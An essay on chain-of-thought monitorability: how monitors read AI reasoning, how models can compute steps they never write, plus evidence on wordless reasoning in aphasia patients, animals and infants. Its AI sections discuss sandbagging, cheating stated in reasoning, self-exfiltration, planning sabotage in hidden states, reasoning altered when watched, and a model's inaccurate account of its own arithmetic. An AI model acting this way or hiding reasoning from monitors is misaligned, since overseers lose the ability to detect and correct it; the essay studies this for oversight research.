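# Overseeing AI reasoning that is not in words

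## Written reasoning and the computation behind it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most leading models now write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train models to do this because it improves their answers on hard problems. People can also read the chain of thought for signs that a model is cheating at a task or planning something its users would object to.

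A chain of thought shows only part of a model's computation. Between one word and the next, the network does billions of calculations that never appear in the text, and some experimental models carry their intermediate results forward as lists of numbers or as images instead of sentences. How much an overseer can learn from the text depends on how much of the reasoning it contains.

### One question through a model

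In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude processes the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?"

Before the network runs, software splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook, gives the number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. In each layer, a step called attention adds information to each vector from the vectors at earlier positions, weighted by relevance. The layer then processes each vector separately. The vector for "state" starts out the same whether the sentence is about Texas or a state of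 confusion. After some layers, it has incorporated information from "the capital of the" and represents a political territory.

A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. After the final layer, the network turns the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. One run through the network is called a forward pass, and it normally yields a single token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again.

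When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude can answer "Austin" straight away. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity representing that Dallas is in Texas, which then connected to activity representing that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas activity for the corresponding California activity, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model made a two-step inference rather than recalling a memorised answer, even though it never wrote the word "Texas". This experiment is a causal intervention, which means it changes an internal state and measures how behaviour changes. It is better evidence than finding a Texas pattern alone, because that pattern might not have affected the answer.

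The model could also have begun by writing "Dallas is in Texas". That sentence hardly matters here, but such sentences matter a great deal on long problems, because information only moves up through the layers during a forward pass. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, at its own position and at earlier ones. Later positions can therefore use a result formed at layer 60 only from layer 61 upwards. To use the result at layer 1, the model has to write it as a token, which then enters the next forward pass as input.

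Some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere conclude in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written chain of thought at some point. The text serves as the model's working memory, but a narrow one, since a choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys less than 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called this reliance on text lucky. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected capable agents to reason entirely in vectors, which would have left overseers with only behaviour to monitor.

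### What a monitor can read

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now commonly use another language model to do the monitoring, which reviews what an AI agent does, what it writes in its chain of thought, or both. If this monitor flags something, the system can block the action or pass the case to a human.

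OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The property may be bad, such as deception, or harmless, such as whether the agent relied on a hint. Monitorability depends on both how capable the monitor is and how easy the agent's reasoning is to follow.

The monitor has three kinds of evidence. The most concrete is the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, the files it edits and the answer it gives. Sensible overseers watch actions because that is where the harm happens, but an action often looks the same whatever the reason behind it. For example, a model may give wrong answers on a test of dangerous abilities because it is failing deliberately, which is known as sandbagging, or because it cannot do the questions.

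The chain of thought can show why a model acted as it did when its actions and outputs don't. OpenAI compared monitors across 24 test environments, and in almost every setting those that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. This is probably partly because developers reward the final answer during training and mostly leave the reasoning ungraded, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answer, including a stated intention to cheat.

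Hidden states are the remaining source. They are complete in one sense, since everything the model computes passes through them, but they are numbers and therefore hard to interpret. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to interpret their tools' output for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. As recently as November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that monitoring could use actions or activations, and added that it had so far also relied on the chain of thought.

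A developer can read its own model's full reasoning, but a customer or a regulator often cannot. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance measures for AI systems in use, reports that as of May 2026 OpenAI gave outside users summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the text itself. Anthropic's service could return the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A summary only describes the chain of thought, so an outsider who reads it is one step further from the computation than someone who reads the full text.

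### A cube folded three ways

A puzzle helps show what the chain of thought might leave out. A cube's net is the flat pattern of six squares that folds up into the cube. A standard test of spatial ability asks what a given net will look like once folded, a skill psychologists call mental folding. *Spatial-DISE* (2025) uses this test for AI models. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) asked people and models to pick the right cube for a net or name the face opposite a given one. The people got about 73% right, compared with the 26% or so expected from guessing.

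Here is a net with a letter on each square:

```
    A
  E B
    C F
    D
```

Which letter ends up opposite E? The answer is F. Imagine three models that all get it right.

One written solution includes every fold. With B flat on the table, A folds up as the back wall, C as the front wall and E as the left wall. D, joined to the free edge of C, folds over as the lid. F, joined to the right-hand edge of C, folds round as the right wall. E is therefore opposite F, since they are the left and right walls.

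Another model passes through internal states that work something like pictures of a half-folded net, then writes one sentence saying that A, B, C and D form a band and E and F close its two ends. The last model writes only "F".

We can use these three to distinguish four things that discussions of AI reasoning often treat as one. One is *reasoning in words*, where the model does its computation through the text it writes. If the model that writes every fold is reasoning this way, its later steps depend on its sentence about C being the front wall, and changing that sentence should change what follows. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the text in roughly this way to test whether a chain of thought affects the answer.

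*Reasoning that is later described in words* is different, because the work is over before the description begins. The sentence about the band is true of the cube, but it may not be true of the model, since the half-folded pictures need not have involved a band. Anthropic's researchers found a real case in which a model's description didn't match its computation. When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which explains addition well but doesn't accurately describe what the network did. The researchers guess that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

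Another kind is *reasoning that could be put into words but is not*. The Dallas question is a clear example, because the single word "Texas" would have stated the missing step. The model that answers only "F" may do something similar, with internal states that represent C at the front and then F on the right, without writing either step down.

Finally, there is *reasoning that may have no adequate wording*. A picture-like state could hold all six faces at once, with the tilt of every letter, and change them all together with each fold. Some description of such a state always exists, since anyone with access to the network could print out the numbers. But Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that a text covering every influence on an answer would amount to a transcript of the whole forward pass. An overseer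 needs an abstraction that names the key factors. An adequate wording is short enough to read and accurate enough to predict what the model will do, and some computations may not have one. Picture-like reasoning can still have an adequate wording, because the way a system encodes information, its representational format, differs from what the information is about. For example, "E is opposite F" is easy to put into words however the model arrived at it.

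The visible output does not show which of these happened. A model that answers only "F" may have worked through steps that are easy to put into words, worked through steps that are not, recalled a memorised answer, or guessed, with a one in five chance of being right. A model that writes six careful sentences about folding may have worked out the answer by writing them, or it may have had the answer before it started and written the sentences to fit it.

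Written reasoning can look honest and still miss the step that determines the answer. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) reproduces the output of a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, that had to choose which of several pictured cubes a net would fold into. The model listed the three pairs of opposite faces, checked the options against its rules and chose C, but the right answer was A. The recorded diagnosis is that the model misplaced neighbouring faces relative to one another after folding. Even a correct list of opposite faces could not have prevented this error, because Wang and colleagues use mirror images as wrong options, and a cube and its mirror image have the same opposite pairs. Checking only the list therefore could not have shown whether the model's answer was right.

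### Need and tendency

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to contain what an overseer is looking for. First, on some tasks a model has to write its reasoning out because it cannot complete the task otherwise. Second, even when it could do the task without writing, it may still be inclined to write down what it is thinking.

The argument that a model needs to put its reasoning into words rests on the one-way flow of information through its layers and on the assumption that it uses words as people do. The architecture guarantees only that some of the information the model uses is in the tokens, which could in principle be a private code. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly do not use such a code, because training on human text strongly inclines them towards ordinary usage.

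Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. A weak model may have to write out its reasoning to solve the cube puzzle, while a stronger one may be able to answer at once, so fewer tasks will require writing as models get better at reasoning silently. The need to write also protects an overseer only against harms that take a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms probably do, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, which would require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave the question open, and accept that some dangerous actions will need little thought.

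A model may tend to write out its reasoning even when its architecture doesn't require it to. Korbak and colleagues say that this tendency is not generally robust. For example, it could weaken if training penalizes long chains of thought, or if the model is aware that someone is reading.

The difference between the two grounds matters most when a monitor finds nothing. A written plan to sabotage a task is alarming whether the model had to write it or merely happened to. But finding no plan in the text is real evidence that there was none if the model could not have planned the sabotage without writing. It is much weaker evidence if the model only tends to write its plans down, since it could have planned in its hidden states.

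Bürger and colleagues argue that "need" is still too coarse, because a model may need to write for one part of a task but not for the part that worries the overseer. Suppose the user adds to the cube puzzle that they hope the answer is D, and the monitor must tell whether this remark swayed the model. At the lowest level of their scale, the model may not need the text at all, and the folds it writes out could merely justify an answer it already had. One level up, the model needs the text to reach its answer, which they take to mean that it would give that answer less than 1% of the time without writing. Lucky guesses could easily exceed that threshold, so they chose tasks with many possible answers. But a model that needs to write out the folds could still process the user's remark separately, in a single forward pass, and never mention it.

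The next level closes that gap by requiring that the model cannot process the remark separately from the written working. The strictest level also requires a run of consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the remark. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that chains of thought become monitorable when that run is long enough, but add that even then the tokens written during the run need not mention the remark.

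## Whether reasoning needs language: evidence from people

Many people would say that they think in words, and some philosophers have held that nobody can have thoughts that are true or false without a language. Others make the weaker claim that language helps with certain problems, or that children need it while they learn to reason. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of evidence against the stronger views.

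Only a fairly modest claim about people matters for reading an AI model's chain of thought: adults do some multi-step reasoning without using the language system at the time. The language system here means the stored words and grammar that let a person produce and understand sentences in speech, writing or sign. The claim could be true even if language is often useful, if children need it to learn arithmetic, and if the reasoning uses symbols of some other kind.

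### The dissociation argument

The case for the claim rests on finding reasoning and language apart:

1. If a kind of reasoning consists of operations on words and grammar, people who lose their words and grammar should lose that reasoning too.
2. In healthy people, the brain areas that handle language should also work harder when the reasoning gets harder.
3. Some people with very little language left still do the reasoning well.
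4. In healthy people, the language areas respond little or not at all to the added difficulty.
5. So that kind of reasoning does not consist of operations on words and grammar.

Studies of patients who have lost language show whether reasoning requires it, while brain imaging shows whether people normally use it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas are active when healthy people interpret pictured events, but that people with severe language loss can still do so.

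A single patient who has clearly lost language but can still reason can refute the claim that reasoning needs language, so studies of two or three patients count for more here than they would elsewhere. A hundred patients who had lost both language and reasoning would prove less, because a stroke often destroys neighbouring brain areas that have different functions.

Reasoning might also survive brain damage that impairs language because it is more robust, even if both draw on the same resource. Psychologists therefore look for the opposite pattern too, impaired reasoning with relatively intact language. Finding both patterns is called a double dissociation. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language, and to people who speak normally after brain damage but have trouble solving problems.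 These cases also mean that fluent language is poor evidence of good reasoning.

### Arithmetic without grammar

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language after brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. One of them, S.O., had been a university professor who knew advanced mathematics. None of the three could put together a new clause. When they had to pick the picture that matched "The lion killed the man" rather than "The man killed the lion", they did no better than guessing.

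Subtraction is like these sentences in that swapping the two terms changes the meaning. The researchers gave the men pairs such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, and similar pairs for division. They also used brackets, which work rather like a clause inside another clause. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6.

| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
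| Matching spoken reversible sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66; guessing gives 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Reversible subtraction (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible division (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The bracket scores are the weakest of the arithmetic results, but the men rarely went wrong by ignoring the brackets. S.A. did so four times, P.R. twice and S.O. once. They could also add brackets to a string of numbers to produce different answers, although P.R. managed this for only two strings out of five.

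S.A. and S.O. might have been calculating in number words, which a person can string together without much grammar. Varley and colleagues think this unlikely, because both men were bad at number words. S.A. turned spoken numbers between 20 and 100 into digits correctly only 46% of the time, yet scored 19 out of 20 on each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If he had been calculating in spoken number words, his trouble with them should have caused errors in his arithmetic.

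Varley and colleagues allow that arithmetic and grammar might still share a mechanism for handling structure. In that case, the brain damage would have stopped patients from using it for language but not for arithmetic written in digits.

The men also had pencil and paper and could write down intermediate steps. They reasoned without language, but they left a trace in digits and brackets that anyone who knew arithmetic could follow. This matters for oversight because it shows that reasoning without words can be visible to others.

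### Other people's beliefs and abstract rules

An overseer would worry more about an AI planning deception without words than about it doing arithmetic that way. To deceive someone, you need to work out what they believe and what would lead them to believe something false. Psychologists test part of this ability with false-belief tasks. In a common version, a familiar container holds something unexpected, and the participant has to judge what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it holds.

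In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that S.A. could reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs despite his severe loss of grammar. Researchers later found similar abilities in another patient, P.H., who could also reason about what one person thinks another person thinks. People can therefore do one of the harder parts of planning a deception without working grammar, though passing these tests doesn't show that they can do the rest.

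Other patients do worse on theory-of-mind tasks. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025) found impairments in people who were losing language to a degenerative disease. Such diseases can also damage memory and attention, which false-belief tasks require, so it is hard to attribute the impairments to language loss alone.

*Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) extended the patient studies to logic. The researchers tested S.A. again, now 78, along with G.S., a 50-year-old who had worked in cybersecurity before a stroke. In one task the patients saw a list of numbers turn into another list, for example 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to infer the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people. On a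 standard test of completing patterns of shapes, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26, both well above average for their ages.

*The Language of Thought is not Language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of this work, adds that both patients could use symbols, numbers and gestures to convey the rules they had found. G.S. drew diagrams of them. These patients, too, could express the results of reasoning that they could not put into sentences.

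There is less evidence on deduction, which means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Kean and colleagues tested it with written arguments, but the patients could not take this test because they could not reliably read the sentences. They did the shape puzzles instead, which also require guessing rules from examples. The evidence on purer deduction comes from brain imaging.

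### What the language areas do during logic

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. In *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) used it to scan 15 students with no training in logic as they considered arguments. Half of the arguments depended on words like "if", "or" and "not". For example, "If both X and Z then not Y" implies that if Y, then either not X or not Z. The other half depended on who did what to whom, so the students had to recognise the same event in a rearranged sentence.

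The students judged each argument twice, once for whether the conclusion followed and once for whether the sentences were grammatical. Since they read the same sentences both times, subtracting the brain response to the grammar task from the response to the inference task should leave the activity due to inference. This activity included the traditional language areas for the rearranged sentences but not for the logical arguments, which activated areas towards the front of the brain. Both kinds of inference also engaged regions that support working memory.

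The conclusion drawn from this design depends on which brain areas process language. Monti and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may reason in an inner "language of thought" that has structured symbols but isn't English or any other spoken language. Kean and colleagues also object that the rearranged sentences probably engaged areas that respond to mental effort in general. Oaksford (2015), in *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, warns that subtracting the brain activity in one task from that in the other can remove the traces of quick, content-based thinking that both tasks share.

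More recent studies first locate each person's language areas by comparing their brain activity when they read sentences and when they read lists of nonsense words. Fedorenko and colleagues call the areas that respond more to sentences the "language network". The network responds to speech, writing and sign, and is sensitive to word meanings and sentence structure. According to them, it is largely inactive when people do arithmetic, understand computer code or think about other people's minds.

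Kean and colleagues used this method with easy and hard arguments. An easy one is "If the box is heavy, it isn't red. The box is heavy. So it isn't red." In the harder version, the second sentence says that the box is red, and the reader has to conclude that it isn't heavy. The language network responded strongly to both, since both involve reading sentences, but no more strongly to the hard ones, even though people were slower and less accurate on them. Inferring number rules raised its activity slightly, by less than a quarter as much as reading sentences did. The extra work activated other brain areas, and these were different for hard arguments and number rules.

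These results suggest that people use language to read the problem, another system to solve it, and language again if they have to state the answer. Functional MRI is slow, so the results don't rule out a brief use of language in between. Kean and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording brain activity from inside the skull.

### Disputes over the general claim

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that people do not need language for any form of thought tested so far. But to test someone with severe aphasia, researchers have to pose the problem in pictures, digits or gestures, so the tests are bound to use problems that people can represent without sentences. If some thoughts, such as a finely qualified legal judgement, exist only in sentences, these tests would tend to miss them.

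In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) replies by rejecting the idea that language has a purpose. Drawing on aesthetics and Noam Chomsky's approach to grammar, Watumull argues that language doesn't merely express thoughts but creates them, mainly for communicating with oneself. This could be true of some thoughts without affecting the cases above, because S.A. did his sums and found his number rules regardless of what language is for. To undermine the evidence from patients, Watumull would have to identify the thoughts that people like S.A. can no longer have.

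Fedorenko and colleagues have also answered a published comment titled "Language is widely distributed throughout the brain". If the comment is right, little activity in the language network would not show that people are reasoning without language. This objection applies less to the patient studies, because they measure the loss of language directly through behaviour.

Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, take the opposite view, that linguistic factors are critically involved in conscious thinking. They compared brain activity in native users of Japanese Sign Language during picture puzzles and signed stories. Activity common to both tasks would support their view of how people ordinarily think, but as with the pictured events, it would not show that people need language to solve the puzzles.

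### What people report about their own thinking

None of this shows how often healthy people think without words in everyday life. The psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey have studied this by giving people a beeper that goes off at random. At each beep, the person notes what was in their mind just before it, and an interviewer later goes through the notes with them.

A 2008 study sampled ten moments of experience from each of 30 students. Mental images occurred in about a third of the moments, inner speech in about a quarter, and unsymbolised thinking in a little over a fifth. In unsymbolised thinking, a person has a definite thought, such as wondering whether a friend will be late, without noticing any words or images for it. The other common experiences were feelings and attention to sensations. A moment could contain more than one kind of experience. People differed widely,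 so the averages are a poor guide to any one person.

Asking people about one recent moment is probably more reliable than asking how they think in general, but the answers still depend on memory, the interview and what the person can notice. The answers also can't show which process produced the thought. A person may hear an inner sentence that only states a result already reached, or notice no words while the language system is active. People's explanations of their own decisions can be wrong in similar ways. In most of the sampled moments, people weren't trying to solve a problem, so the study is better evidence that thought can feel wordless than that people can reason through several steps without words.

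### Four objections from language loss and distraction

All of the patients learned language before they lost it, so language may have built the abilities that survived. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics. There is also evidence that teaching children a word such as "same" helps them solve problems about relations between things. But Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children whose parents do not sign, who may spend years with little or no language. These children suffer for it, and some kinds of reasoning develop late, but they can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. Language therefore helps people acquire these abilities but does not seem to be strictly necessary for acquiring them.

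A more serious worry is that people with "severe aphasia" may still have some language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* raises this objection to the famous case studies. In that study, the patients with the least language, who did very badly even at matching single words to pictures, also reasoned badly. Those who had mainly lost grammar reasoned relatively well, perhaps because they still had some inner speech.

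The patients' scores partly support this objection. G.S. could name 47 of 60 pictures in speech or writing, and S.A. still understood most single words. Varley and Siegal (2002), in *Words, grammar, and number concepts*, themselves propose that language helps thinking more through vocabulary than through grammar. But single words are not enough for these tasks. To tell 13 − 59 from 59 − 13, a person must track which number is subtracted from which, and the men could not track the roles of nouns in a sentence. So there is strong evidence for reasoning without grammar, but weaker evidence for reasoning without any words.

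Studies of larger groups often find that language and reasoning decline together. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, damage to several language-related areas was associated with poor exact calculation, but the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for the severity of each patient's aphasia. Exact calculation may use language, or the two abilities may depend on neighboring brain areas that the same strokes damage. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* discusses 14 patients with one form of progressive aphasia. They had most trouble with calculation, and their overall difficulty with numbers remained after researchers controlled for language, so language loss does not explain these patients' whole deficit.

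The last objection comes from experiments on healthy people who are kept busy speaking. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall, turned people around until they lost their bearings and asked them where it was. The shape of the room narrows the answer to two opposite corners, and the coloured wall shows which of the two is correct. Adults normally combined the two clues. While repeating speech aloud, they tended to rely on shape alone, as young children and rats do. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect, so general distraction did not seem to be the cause.

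This is good evidence that speaking interferes with how adults usually find the corner. It is less clear whether speaking interferes with the brain's network for meaning and grammar. Kean and colleagues point out that repeating speech engages different areas, which handle hearing and pronouncing words. They also argue that many such studies lack an equally difficult nonverbal task for comparison. Even if people normally use words to combine the clues, they may have another way of doing it. Fedorenko and colleagues note that some people with severe aphasia can still find their way around.

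### From brains to language models

Evidence from people shows that reasoning without language is possible, so an overseer cannot assume that a system must form sentences to carry out several dependent steps, or that a system that explains its reasoning badly must be reasoning badly. The evidence also gives some hope for oversight, because G.S. could draw a rule that he could not state.

S.A.'s case does not show that a network trained on text reasons without language. He had spent decades seeing and handling things and dealing with people before he fell ill, and human brains have separate areas for reasoning and language. A model trained only on text had to learn its reasoning from language. In MIT's *Separating logic and language*, Kean suggests that comparing such models with the human brain might help researchers design future ones. This leaves open whether the models separate reasoning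 from language in anything like the way the brain does.

Taking away a model's chain of thought is more like taking away the patients' pencil and paper than taking away their language, because the network keeps everything it learned from text. Claude got from Dallas to Austin through a step, "Texas", that it did not write down. We cannot tell from this alone whether its internal activity for Texas works like a word, a picture or neither.

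## How thought without words is inferred from behaviour

The aphasia patients could gesture or draw to show what they had worked out. Infants and animals cannot report their thinking on request, so psychologists infer it from what they choose, where they look and how long they take.

An animal's choice of a cup with food in it is evidence of reasoning only if an animal that did not reason would probably have chosen differently. Researchers therefore have to think of simpler processes that would lead to the same choice, then set up a situation in which those processes would lead to a different one. Much of the progress in this field has come from critics who thought of a simpler process that the original researchers had missed.

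### A horse that answered questions

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans drew crowds by answering questions with taps of his hoof. His owner and trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could read, count, add and work out the day of the week of a given date. Hans also answered questions from other people, which made a deliberate trick by von Osten unlikely.

A horse might tap out the right total because it can add, or because it keeps tapping until something about the questioner changes. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by having someone who does not know the answer ask the question. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing several of the horse's supposed skills this way, comparing trials where the questioner knew the answer with trials where the questioner did not.

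| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody but the horse could know the total.

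Pfungst then looked for the cue. He fitted Hans with large blinders and asked questions from where the horse could hear but not see him. Hans got 2 of 35 right. When the questioner stepped into view, Hans got 89% right with the blinders still on, so discomfort from the blinders does not explain the failures. Pfungst eventually found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They did this without meaning to. According to the podcast Skeptoid, Pfungst later played the horse's part, tapping with his hand until he saw a change in the questioner, and could read 23 of 25 people.

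The podcast also reports von Osten's explanation, which was that Hans could tell when questioners did not know the answer, lost respect for them and stopped cooperating. The tests with blinders count against this, because the questioners knew the answer and Hans still failed.

Controls can fail without anyone noticing. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper, who did know them, was standing nearby. When Hans wore an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who assumed he had not seen the questioner in those trials, as von Osten did, would have concluded that he did not need to.

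### Finding food by exclusion

In *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes* (2004), the psychologist Josep Call put food in one of two opaque cups. He then either showed the apes that one cup was empty or shook the empty cup, which made no sound, and let them choose. As a group, they picked the other cup, although they had neither seen nor heard food in it.

When a shaken cup makes no noise, an ape would choose the other cup if it reasoned that the food was in one of the two and not in the shaken one. It would also do this if it disliked shaken cups that make no noise, or if it had learned during the study that a rattle means food. Call's control tests counted against the last two explanations, and against unintended cues from the experimenter or the smell of the food.

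Cues from people are a bigger problem when testing some species than others. Brauer, Kaminski and colleagues, in *Making inferences about the location of hidden food*, gave dogs and apes a series of such choices. Dogs were better at using human signals such as pointing, while apes were better at using physical evidence such as the noise of food in a shaken cup. So when a dog finds food in front of someone who knows where it is, there is more reason than with an ape to suspect that it followed the person's cues, as Hans did.

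An ape might also just avoid any cup it has seen to be empty. With two cups, this leads to the same choice as an inference would. Call (2022) reports in *The “avoid the empty cup” hypothesis* that avoidance does not explain how apes choose among three cups.

### Looking times and pupils

Infants of 12 months are poor at searching under cups, but they tend to look longer at things they did not expect. In 2018, Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues used this to test for the same either-or inference in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*. Infants of 12 and 19 months watched films in which two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, disappeared behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, with only its top visible. The screen then dropped to reveal, say, the umbrella. An infant who can reason by exclusion should expect the doll to be in the cup.

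Half the time, the cup turned out to contain a second umbrella. The 19-month-olds looked at the umbrella for an average of 10.5 seconds and at the doll for 7.7 seconds. The 12-month-olds looked at the umbrella for 7.6 seconds and at the doll for 6.2 seconds.

A second version tested whether the infants had just found it odd to see the same object twice in a row. The umbrella came out from behind the screen, stayed in view briefly and went back. Then either the umbrella or the doll came out. The doll should have been in the cup, so the umbrella was now the expected result, even though it meant seeing the same object twice. Infants of both ages looked longer at the doll. If they had been reacting to the repetition, they would have looked longer at the umbrella.

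Looking times at the end of a film do not show when an inference happened. The researchers therefore made films for comparison in which infants saw which object went into the cup, so they had nothing to infer when the umbrella came out. Infants who had something to infer had wider pupils at that moment, a sign of mental effort. They also shifted their gaze from the umbrella to the cup more often, in 71% of trials compared with 50%. Adults showed the same pattern, but faster.

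Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, proposed a process that needs no "or" or "not". The infant keeps a running record of which objects are where. When the cup takes one object, the infant loses track of both. When the umbrella appears, the infant updates the record to place the umbrella behind the screen and the remaining object in the cup. This update takes effort, and it happens at the moment when the pupils widened. Jasbi and colleagues point out that the gaze shifts were not significant when the 12-month-olds were analysed separately, and ask that researchers specify such predictions before they collect data.

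Looking times could not easily distinguish these two accounts, because the accounts differ mainly in whether the infant's record contains logical symbols. In both, the infant works out without words what is in the cup, using evidence about something else.

### One guess at a time

In *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020), Leahy and Carey suggest a simpler explanation for both the apes and the infants: animals and children under about four cannot hold two possibilities open, so they guess and treat the guess as fact. If an ape guesses the left-hand cup and then sees that it is empty, it makes a new guess, which can only be the right-hand cup. Infants who guessed wrongly about the umbrella have to change their minds when it appears, so their pupils widen and they look at the cup. When infants have already seen what went into the cup, they have no guess to correct.

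Researchers use three cups to separate guessing from reasoning. They hide one sticker in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups, without letting the child see which of the pair holds it. A child who understands that the pair is uncertain will always take the single cup. A child who picks blindly will take it a third of the time. A child who guesses where the second sticker is, and treats the guess as certain, will take the single cup half the time, because two cups then seem equally sure to hold a sticker. Chimpanzees and children of two and three choose the single cup about half the time.

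Group averages can hide what individuals do, since half of the children might always choose correctly while the others never do. Leahy et al. (2025) report that the pattern of errors instead suggests that every older two-year-old chooses the single cup with a probability of one half. It is hard to think of another simple process that would produce this number.

Another test uses a pipe shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a treat into the top, and it may come out of either arm. Anyone who sees both possibilities can cover both arms. Apes and children of two and a half almost always cover just one, and apes have kept doing so for up to 96 trials.

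Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, found contrary evidence. They hid a whole grape under one of two cups, let chimpanzees choose a cup, and then offered to swap it for half a grape. A chimpanzee that believes its guess is right has no reason to swap. The chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11% of trials when they had seen where the whole one went, and in about 53% when a screen had blocked their view. They might simply have learned to swap whenever they saw a screen, so in another experiment the researchers hid the grape behind a screen every time and varied only the number of cups. The chimpanzees took the half grape about a tenth of the time with one cup and more than a third of the time with two.

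In a further experiment, Jones and Call showed the chimpanzees what was in the cup they had not chosen. The chimpanzees mostly kept their own cup if the other was empty, and mostly took the half grape if the other had contained the whole one. An earlier version had given a weaker result, with no significant difference overall. Jones and Call accept that the animals may have been adjusting probabilities instead of making a strict deduction. Still, Leahy and Carey's account in its original form looks wrong for chimpanzees, although it remains the better explanation of why they do so badly with three cups.

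*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* uses a calculation to argue against the idea that infants guess and then revise. It assumes that an infant whose guess fails guesses again at random. The first guess is right half the time and the second corrects half of the remaining errors, so the infant ends up right 75% of the time. The infants in the study had to work out which object another person preferred, and earlier research suggests that infants cannot do this if the person seems to choose inconsistently in a quarter of cases. But Leahy and Carey suppose that a child who drops one guess moves to the other option. Such an infant would end up right every time, so the calculation does not count against their account.

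This dispute matters for judging what a wordless reasoner can plan. A system that acts on one guess can find food and correct its mistakes, but it cannot prepare for two incompatible outcomes at once, which careful deception often requires.

### False-belief tests and their replications

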